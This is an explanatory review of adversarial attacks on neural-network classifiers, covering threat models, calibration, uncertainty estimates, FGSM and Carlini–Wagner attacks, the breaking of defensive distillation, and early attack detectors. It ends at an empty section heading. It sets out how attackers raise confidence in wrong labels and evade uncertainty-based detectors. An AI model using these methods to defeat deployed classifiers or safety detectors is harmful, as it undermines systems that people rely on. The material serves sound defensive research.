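# Adversarial attacks on neural networks: defences, uncertainty estimates and trusted deployment

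## Attacks, uncertainty estimates and what a deployer needs from them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also lists malicious programs that pass a malware filter, advertisements that get past an ad-blocker and spoken commands that a digital assistant misrecognises.

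Most classifiers also output a number that looks like a measure of how much to trust each answer, and researchers have worked hard to develop better measures. If the number indicated low confidence whenever an attack succeeded, a hospital or a carmaker could set aside the low-confidence answers and act on the rest. Assessing whether this is possible requires some terms from computer security and statistics.

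### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. It takes in a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel that makes 3,072 numbers per picture. From these the network computes one score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

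pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and frog into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. It is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training uses the gradient of the loss, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. The gradient can also be calculated with respect to the input, giving 3,072 rates, one for each number in the picture. An attacker can use these rates to work out which way to change each pixel value to increase the loss. Most attack algorithms do this while keeping the input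 within a permitted region.

### What the attacker may change

For an input x with true label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the network and L the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this maximisation as the very definition of attacking a network. The altered input x + δ counts as an adversarial example if the network's label for it is no longer y. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

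A budget must specify how distance is measured. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget caps every value separately. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for CIFAR-10, alongside an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it uses an L∞ budget of 4/255.

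The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit different attacks, so resistance under one distance does not prove resistance under the other. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times what the L2 budget allows. An attacker with the L2 budget could use all of it to move one value by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids.

All this depends on the assumption that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. That is reasonable for photographs and a limit of 8/255. It is irrelevant to malware, because an attacker can rewrite as much of a program as they like provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a model that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom.

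### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label rather than just any wrong label. In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs being classified as harmless.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the label. A black-box attacker can get around this limit by training a substitute network, building adversarial examples against it and sending those to the real target. If they fool the target too, the attack has transferred. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, note that using a substitute also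 reduces the number of queries to the target, which gives its owner less chance to notice the attack.

Researchers prefer to test defences in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights, even though few real attackers do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this setting permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who can predict one output before the vector is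 added can subtract that prediction from the final output to recover the vector.

The adaptive attack follows from the same principle. The attacker designs it after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of how that defence works. Existing attacks with default settings are a weak test because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. A new defence may defeat them merely by making its gradients useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist, which is known as gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very little use.

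Attack success rates from different threat models are not comparable because they measure different risks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades performance.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute that ideal figure for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical time. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model labels 9,200 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and an attack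 then flips 4,000 of them. Its clean accuracy is 92% and its measured robust accuracy is 52%. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 5,200 pictures, so 52% is an upper bound on the ideal figure, and a better attack can only lower it. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, give a lower bound.

Testing a model with random noise is no substitute for attacking it, because an attacker can follow the gradient towards a failure instead of relying on chance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

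### Confidence and calibration

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. A model for which it does mean that is calibrated. Among 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort n predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its size:

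ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its predictions on half its inputs and is right on 85% of them, and assigns 0.6 on the other half and is right on 60%. Its expected calibration error is 0.025.

The standard fix for miscalibrated confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 1 by two, for example, lowers the top confidence from 0.84 to 0.63 but leaves the same class first. Temperature scaling therefore does not change classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, and for the same reason it cannot correct a wrong answer under attack.

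Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent image models tend to be less confident on ordinary data than their accuracy warrants. Guo and colleagues had found earlier networks badly overconfident, and people still cite that result as though it held for all networks. For one of the recent models, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the calibration error on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016, but it helped less on more heavily corrupted images. For another, EVA, temperature scaling raised the error by 0.034 at the harshest level of corruption.

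Calibration is a property of averages over a population of inputs, and it can fail when that population changes. An attacker changes the population deliberately. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that attacks can significantly harm calibration.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 between two classes can arise in two ways. A model that predicts the toss of a fair coin should give heads 0.5 however many tosses it has seen. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs may also give each class 0.5 when it is shown a picture of something else. That uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge that the right data could supply.

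One softmax output cannot tell these cases apart, but a collection of networks can, at least in principle. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, picture many networks that all fit the training data. Near the data they have to agree. Far from it nothing constrains them, and each gives its own more or less arbitrary answer. Information theory puts a number on the disagreement. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out it is, and for M networks with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄,

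H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is total predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and researchers usually read it as aleatoric. What remains, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which they read as epistemic. It is zero when all the networks agree and can never exceed the total. Two networks are enough to show how it works:

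| Case | Probabilities of the first class | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Mild disagreement | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The identity is exact, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls it a trivial result of information theory, but it is less clear what its terms measure. In the last row, the two networks choose different labels, yet the mutual information is almost zero. On real data, the terms often fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, cites an ensemble trained on ImageNet whose estimates of the two were almost perfectly correlated, and *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*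 (2024) found that neither this decomposition nor a rival one separated them. The two quantities do not even have an agreed definition, according to *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026). It seems safest to treat mutual information as one more score and to test how useful it is for each task.

### Where the collection of networks comes from

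Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead. It starts from a prior distribution, which the training data D turn into a posterior, and the prediction is an average over that posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

No one can evaluate this integral exactly for a deep network. The most faithful approximation, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws sample networks from the posterior, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights in *Attacking Bayes*. Variational inference scales to much larger networks by fitting a simpler distribution in place of the posterior. However, according to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the usual versions cluster around one of many solutions and so understate epistemic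 uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout is a variational method that takes relatively little compute. During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step to keep units from relying too much on one another. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same picture through the network perhaps dozens of times, which gives varying answers. Their average is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Any network that already has dropout layers can do this without retraining. Like other variational methods, Monte Carlo dropout tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data, and the chosen dropout rate affects how uncertain the model appears.

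A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting points, without any Bayesian machinery. Since the networks tend to arrive at quite different solutions, their disagreement is more informative than disagreement among dropout samples. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once each member is properly calibrated. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. The tests behind the reputation of ensembles also used ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar data, but no inputs chosen to defeat them.

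In selective prediction, a system answers only when an uncertainty score s(x), often the total predictive entropy, is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains and may pass the case to a person. Lowering τ reduces the number of answers and, if the score is reliable, the share of those answers that are wrong. A detector can also reject inputs, though it may be a separate model trained for that purpose.

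### What a deployer might want

"Robust uncertainty" can mean several things, and a deployer should ask which one is meant. The most demanding meaning is that the model's prediction stays correct under attack, which robust accuracy measures without requiring an uncertainty estimate. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* that this is the proper goal for small perturbations, since a person would still recognise the picture and have no reason to abstain.

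A deployer might settle for a system that flags its wrong answers. Testing such a system means measuring the share of successful attacks it rejects and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Both are needed because a system could catch every attack by rejecting every input. Whether a flag is enough depends on who receives it. A clinic can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, but a car at speed may have no person available to make the decision.

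The deployer may instead need the uncertainty score to stay accurate under attack, even when the label is correct. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) studies perturbations that raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label. These perturbations do not affect robust accuracy. In the clinic, lowering confidence would send the radiologist too many clear cases, and raising it would keep ambiguous cases from reaching them.

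Good calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee any of this, as an invented example shows. A factory takes 10,000 sensor readings of each part to decide whether it is sound or cracked. Half the parts are cracked. Readings average +0.02 for a sound part and −0.02 for a cracked one, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, so a single reading gives almost no information about the part. The sum S of all the readings is informative because it averages +200 for sound parts and −200 for cracked ones, with a standard deviation of 100. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a part is sound are 0.04 × S. A model that outputs the corresponding probability is perfectly calibrated and classifies 97.7% of parts correctly. For a typical sound part, the log-odds are 8 and the model's confidence is 99.97%.

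An attacker who can shift each reading by up to 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the noise, can lower every reading of that sound part by the full amount. This takes S from 200 to −200, and the model classifies the part as cracked with 99.97% confidence. If the attacker shifts every part's readings by 0.04 towards the wrong label, accuracy falls to 2.3% while average confidence stays at 97.7%. No threshold helps, because the altered readings of sound parts have exactly the same distribution as the genuine readings of cracked ones. The attacker can also reduce the model's confidence without changing the label. Lowering each reading of the sound part by 0.019 brings S down to 10. The model still classifies the part as sound, but with only 60% confidence, so a clear case goes to manual inspection. More data or an ensemble would not help, since the model already has the true probabilities and no epistemic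 uncertainty remains.

Real networks can behave at least as badly. Grabinski and colleagues ran a white-box attack on ordinarily trained CIFAR networks and found that the networks were, on average, more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The defender may still have a better chance with photographs than in the factory, because an attacked photograph could be unlike any ordinary photograph. On Gal and Smith's account, networks that agree on familiar inputs ought to disagree on such an image.

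## 2013 to 2016: the discovery of adversarial examples and the first defences

The hope that an attacked input will be unlike ordinary data dates from at least 2013, as does an attack that frustrates it. Both appear in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that its authors posted online in 2017. Earlier work on evasion had dealt with linear and other simple classifiers. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any classifier whose output has a gradient, including neural networks. Their classifiers compute a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attack lowers the score step by step while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. It continues past zero to make the classifier confidently wrong, because a defender could catch files that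 barely pass by moving the threshold slightly.

They tried this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented as counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who had only a substitute model, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well.

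Neural networks seemed much more robust, but for a bad reason. Their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled on most files. Biggio and colleagues got it moving with a second term, which pulls the file towards regions where legitimate files are common:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here the xᵢ are n legitimate files, k is a function that shrinks with distance, h sets how fast it shrinks and λ sets the weight of the term. The term is included because a classifier has little evidence about regions where data are sparse, so its score there is more or less arbitrary. Biggio and colleagues suggested that defenders could also use this fact by penalising "blind spots", sparse regions that the classifier labels legitimate.

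Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify the image as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They approximated this change with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, by minimising c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) for different values of c. The method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although the average distortion was only 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

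Adversarial examples were surprising because a network that does well on new pictures ought to do well on near-copies of pictures it already gets right. Tests with random noise had supported this expectation. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero with a distortion of about 0.06.

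The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks, each on a different half of the MNIST training images. Minimal perturbations made for one network raised the other's error only to 5.9%, but scaling them up to a distortion of 0.1 raised it to 43%. Random noise of that size gave an error of 2.7%. So the weakness could not be just an accident of one training run or one sample of data.

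### The linear explanation and a one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity was enough to explain adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η changes its logit by w·η. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker increases the logit most by moving every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If there are n weights of average magnitude m, the logit moves by εmn. For a given ε and m, an attacker can therefore move the logit further in a larger image without changing any pixel by more.

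Take a classifier with two classes and 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, whose weights are all 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. With ε = 8/255, the aligned perturbation shifts the logit by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09. The pixels change by the same amount in both cases. Now suppose that an input has a logit of z = +1, which gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or 73%. As the attacker's budget grows, the aligned perturbation has these effects:

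| Budget | Logit | Answer | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | right | 73% |
| 1/255 | +0.4 | right | 60% |
| 2/255 | −0.2 | wrong | 55% |
| 4/255 | −1.4 | wrong | 80% |
| 8/255 | −3.8 | wrong | 98% |

Confidence falls until the input reaches the decision boundary, then rises on the other side. A rule that sets aside answers below 70% confidence would catch the attack at 2/255 but miss it at 4/255 and 8/255. At the full budget, the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer is far higher than its original confidence in the right one.

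Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts, because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear close to x, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation, while projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small gradient steps. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, the fast gradient sign method caused a network with piecewise-linear units to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at a budget of 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

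Two obvious remedies did little to reduce the error. Adding random noise to the training digits left it between 86% and 91%. Averaging twelve networks trained from different random starting points left it at 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. Training on the attacked digits cut the error to 17.9% against the same one-step attack, but the network's average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4%.

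### Defensive distillation

Gradient-based attacks depend on the output changing quickly as the input changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make it change slowly. They adapted distillation, a way of training a small network to copy a large one, and used the temperature T, the number that divides the logits before the softmax:

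1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these "soft labels", again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, and Papernot and colleagues expected this to keep the second network from fitting individual examples too tightly. They also showed that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input if the logits stay fixed. They thought the trained weights would preserve this effect once the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

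"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested distillation against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, altering up to 112 input values per image. For each of 100 test images, the attack tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and some of the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

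Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explained why the gradients vanished. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for being divided by T. When the division stops at step 4, the large logits go straight into the softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100, and the second class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient rounds to zero too, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by T again was enough to make the L-BFGS attack work. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking. The near-certain probabilities are also a side effect of the procedure, so they are a poor guide to how likely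 the answer is to be right.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner did more than repair the old attacks. For a target class t, the L2 version of their own attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ , −κ )

where Z denotes the logits. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival and then overtakes it, until the lead reaches κ. A search over c finds the smallest value that still produces a success, and a change of variables keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

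Using logits avoids the saturated softmax of a distilled network and also helps on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner observed that the target's logit changes almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial counterpart, so one value of c can balance the two terms throughout. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used, depends on probabilities instead, and its average gradient rose from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search makes it move too fast later and end with a needlessly large perturbation. Of the seven objectives Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best.

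The attack succeeded on every image tested, on distilled and ordinary networks alike. Distillation made the attack somewhat harder, raising the average L2 perturbation for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But the distillation temperature, which had seemed important, had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation needed (−0.05).

κ is the most important part of the formula for anyone hoping to detect attacks by their low confidence. At κ = 0, the search can stop as soon as the target class ties with the next most likely class. The target's confidence is then at most about 50%, and a simple threshold would catch many such examples. A lead of κ makes the target at least e^κ times as probable as any other class. With ten classes, κ = 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94% and κ = 10 guarantees 99.96%. The attacker can therefore set the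 confidence in advance, although higher confidence requires a larger perturbation. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, describes evasion in general as maximising the classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

A larger κ also makes an example more likely to transfer to another network. Almost all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, and all of them transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one at κ = 40. An attacker could therefore defeat the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

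### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability that lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. This would explain why they rarely appear in test sets or result from random noise. Of the proposed explanations, it also offers the most hope of detecting attacks. If attacks fall where there are no data, a model of the data's density should flag them, and so should disagreement between networks.

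Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. As they moved an image further along the gradient's sign, the wrong answer persisted over a wide, unbroken range. Different models also tended to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which is hard to explain if each model has its own pockets. A model trained to represent the distribution of the digits was also vulnerable, with an error of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% on attacked ones. These results do not prove that attacked images have a normal density, but they do show that low density, if the images have it, need not be visible in a classifier's answers. Later work on a synthetic task with two concentric spheres found adversarial examples exactly where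 the data lie.

If the linear explanation is right, softmax confidence is a poor way to detect abnormal inputs, because logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. One of Goodfellow's networks gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of images of pure noise. Disagreement between networks should not help much either if they have all learned similar weights. Radial basis function networks might do better, because they respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow one misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This was the most hopeful early result for uncertainty estimates, but the attack took only one step and was not designed to keep confidence high, and the model was too simple to be accurate. When the team tried deeper versions, those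 that resisted attack could not fit their training data well.

A third explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label y = ±1, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted perturbation, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0. Many patterns could be useful without being robust, such as the summed sensor readings in the factory example, which identify cracked parts very well until someone shifts each reading slightly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, including patterns that people cannot see.

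To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network took it for some other class, then relabelled it as that class. The new training set looked entirely mislabelled to a person. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Some useful information about visible shapes might have leaked into the random version, so a second version used the same wrong class for every image of a given original class. Anything the network learned from visible shapes would then lower its test accuracy, but it still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

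This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that attacks use them, but Ilyas and colleagues allowed that there might be other causes too. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and ran the resulting images through four others that differed only in their random starting points. If the four networks' average output hardly moved, the researchers called the example a "bug" of the attacked network. If it moved about as far as the distance between real images of the two classes, the attack had changed features that all the networks used. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks moved the average by less than a tenth of that distance, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

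Crawford and colleagues did not test detection, but their result suggests that disagreement between networks could help reveal attacks with a tiny perturbation budget. Many of these attacks exploit quirks of one network and would not change the others' predictions in the same way. They are also unstable. When the researchers deliberately made examples that would not transfer between networks, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases. At the usual budget of 8/255, the attack mostly changes the same features in the other networks as in the attacked one, so predictions within an ensemble would differ much less. The researchers also attacked only a single network, whereas an adaptive attacker would target the whole ensemble.

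More recent work also shows how heavily a network can come to depend on fragile features. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face-recognition networks to rely more on such features, to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in the training data. In one network, the share of reconstructions that a separate model matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. The networks stayed accurate on ordinary faces but became more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

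If fragile features are the main cause, a network's uncertainty is unlikely to reveal an attack, because the altered image contains real evidence for the wrong class. A separate detector might still reveal it, because a perturbed photograph of a cat combines a cat's shape with a dog's fragile features, and such combinations may be rare in ordinary photographs. They may be hard to pick out, though, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features can be entangled with the robust ones that people recognise.

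## 2017: uncertainty and density as detectors, and how ten detectors were broken

By early 2017 defensive distillation had failed, and no published defence could reliably classify strongly attacked images. Several groups therefore tried to build systems that would detect an attack and refuse to answer. A later proof showed that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked images correctly, but at the time detection looked much easier.

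Detection would also have been useful. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, pointed out that a semi-autonomous machine could respond to an alarm by switching off its autonomous mode, calling a person and warning them that someone might be tampering with its input. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that detection should be possible in theory. They reasoned that if attacked inputs had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would get them right, so the distributions must differ and a statistical test should be able to find the difference.

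This argument leaves out the labels. In the factory example, the classifier misclassified the altered readings even though they had exactly the same distribution as genuine ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacked photographs differ from ordinary ones.

### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and that an attack pushes an image off this surface. They proposed two scores to detect when this happens.

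The first score measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the network has assigned to it. Distance between pixels is a poor guide to resemblance, so Feinman and colleagues used the activations of the last hidden layer, φ(x), which are the numbers from which the network computes its logits. For an image x with predicted class t, the kernel density score is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

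where the xᵢ are the training images of class t, |Xₜ| is their number and σ sets how quickly the influence of each one fades with distance. With σ = 1 and three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the score is 0.39. If the distances grow to 2, 2.5 and 3, it falls to 0.007. The detector flags an image whose score is below a threshold.

Density is little help when an attacked image ends up close to the training images of the wrong class. Such an image may still lie near a decision boundary, though, where small changes to the network would change its answer. The second score looks for this with Monte Carlo dropout. From the lists of probabilities p₁ to p_T that T dropout passes give, it computes

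U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖(1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ‖²

This is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, added up over the classes. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes, but three are enough for an example with two classes:

| Pass | Correct class | Wrong class | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

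The squared lengths average 0.74, while the average prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has a squared length of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The score is the difference, 0.16. At a threshold of 0.02, which is realistic for MNIST, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation for which all three passes give (0.1, 0.9). The average squared length and the squared length of the average are both 0.82, so the score is zero. The formula measures only whether the passes agree, and they can agree on the wrong class.

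Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that this score is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. This gives a somewhat improvised formula a better theoretical basis, but it also reveals a weakness that both measures share. Mutual information cannot exceed the total predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident also forces the mutual information down. Similarly, U(x) cannot exceed one minus the squared length of the average prediction. Once the passes give the wrong class an average probability of 99%, the score is at most 0.0199, just under the threshold in the example.

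Feinman and colleagues tested their scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They combined the two scores in a simple classifier and trained it on examples from the same attack methods they used for testing. Its area under the curve was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. This figure is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy one, so guessing would score 50%.

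None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, but one lowered the dropout uncertainty without using any knowledge of dropout, an early sign that attackers could defeat this score. It repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps and kept pushing the image further into the wrong class long after the network had changed its answer. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of the resulting images had a higher dropout score than the originals, compared with 83.4% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer. The density score made up for this, falling in 98.8% of cases.

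### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

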